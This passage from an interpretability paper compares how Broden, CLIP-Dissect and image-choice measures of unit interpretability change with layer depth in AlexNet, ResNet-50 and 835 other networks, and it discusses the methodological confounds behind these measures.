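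| Image choice by people | nine networks | no substantial trend in most, a rise in the two trained like CLIP |
| Automated image choice | 835 networks | falls in the first fifth, rises, then drops in the last tenth |

Only the Broden counts rise steadily from the first layer. Two of the other measures, the share of describable units and the automated score, fall at first, then rise through most of the network. The fall in AlexNet could be chance, because conv1 has only 96 units, but the automated score falls at a similar depth in a far larger sample. This suggests that the rise after the first few layers is at least partly real, and that Broden underrates the earliest layers compared with those just after them.

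However, the rows differ in more than the label list. AlexNet has five convolutional layers and the ResNet-50 has 49, so even the output of its layer1 comes after ten convolutions. The AlexNet raters saw highlighted regions, whereas CLIP-Dissect and the image-choice tests average a unit's activation over the whole image. Averaging changes which images represent an early unit. A photograph that is red all over ranks above one with a small patch of vivid red, which probably makes the common colour easier to notice whether or not the method uses an annotated list.

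The tasks differ too. A unit counts as a Broden detector if it outlines a concept, a CLIP-Dissect description succeeds if people accept it, and an image-choice test requires only a visible resemblance. The results also depend on which units were tested. The AlexNet study judged Broden labels only for describable units, the CLIP-Dissect study judged randomly chosen ones, and both image-choice studies left out the first layer.

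The measures without annotated labels also give different results for late layers. In the ResNet-50, layer3 ends about four fifths of the way through the network, where the automated score is usually close to its peak. But layer3 got the lowest crowd ratings for its CLIP-Dissect descriptions in both ResNets. The ratings then rise in layer4, roughly where the automated score drops. One possible reason is that people can recognise the patterns in layer3 but no single English word describes them, while units in layer4 are closer to nameable classes. Alternatively, these two ResNets may differ from the average of 835 networks. Running the image-choice test on the same units whose descriptions people rated would help show which explanation is right.
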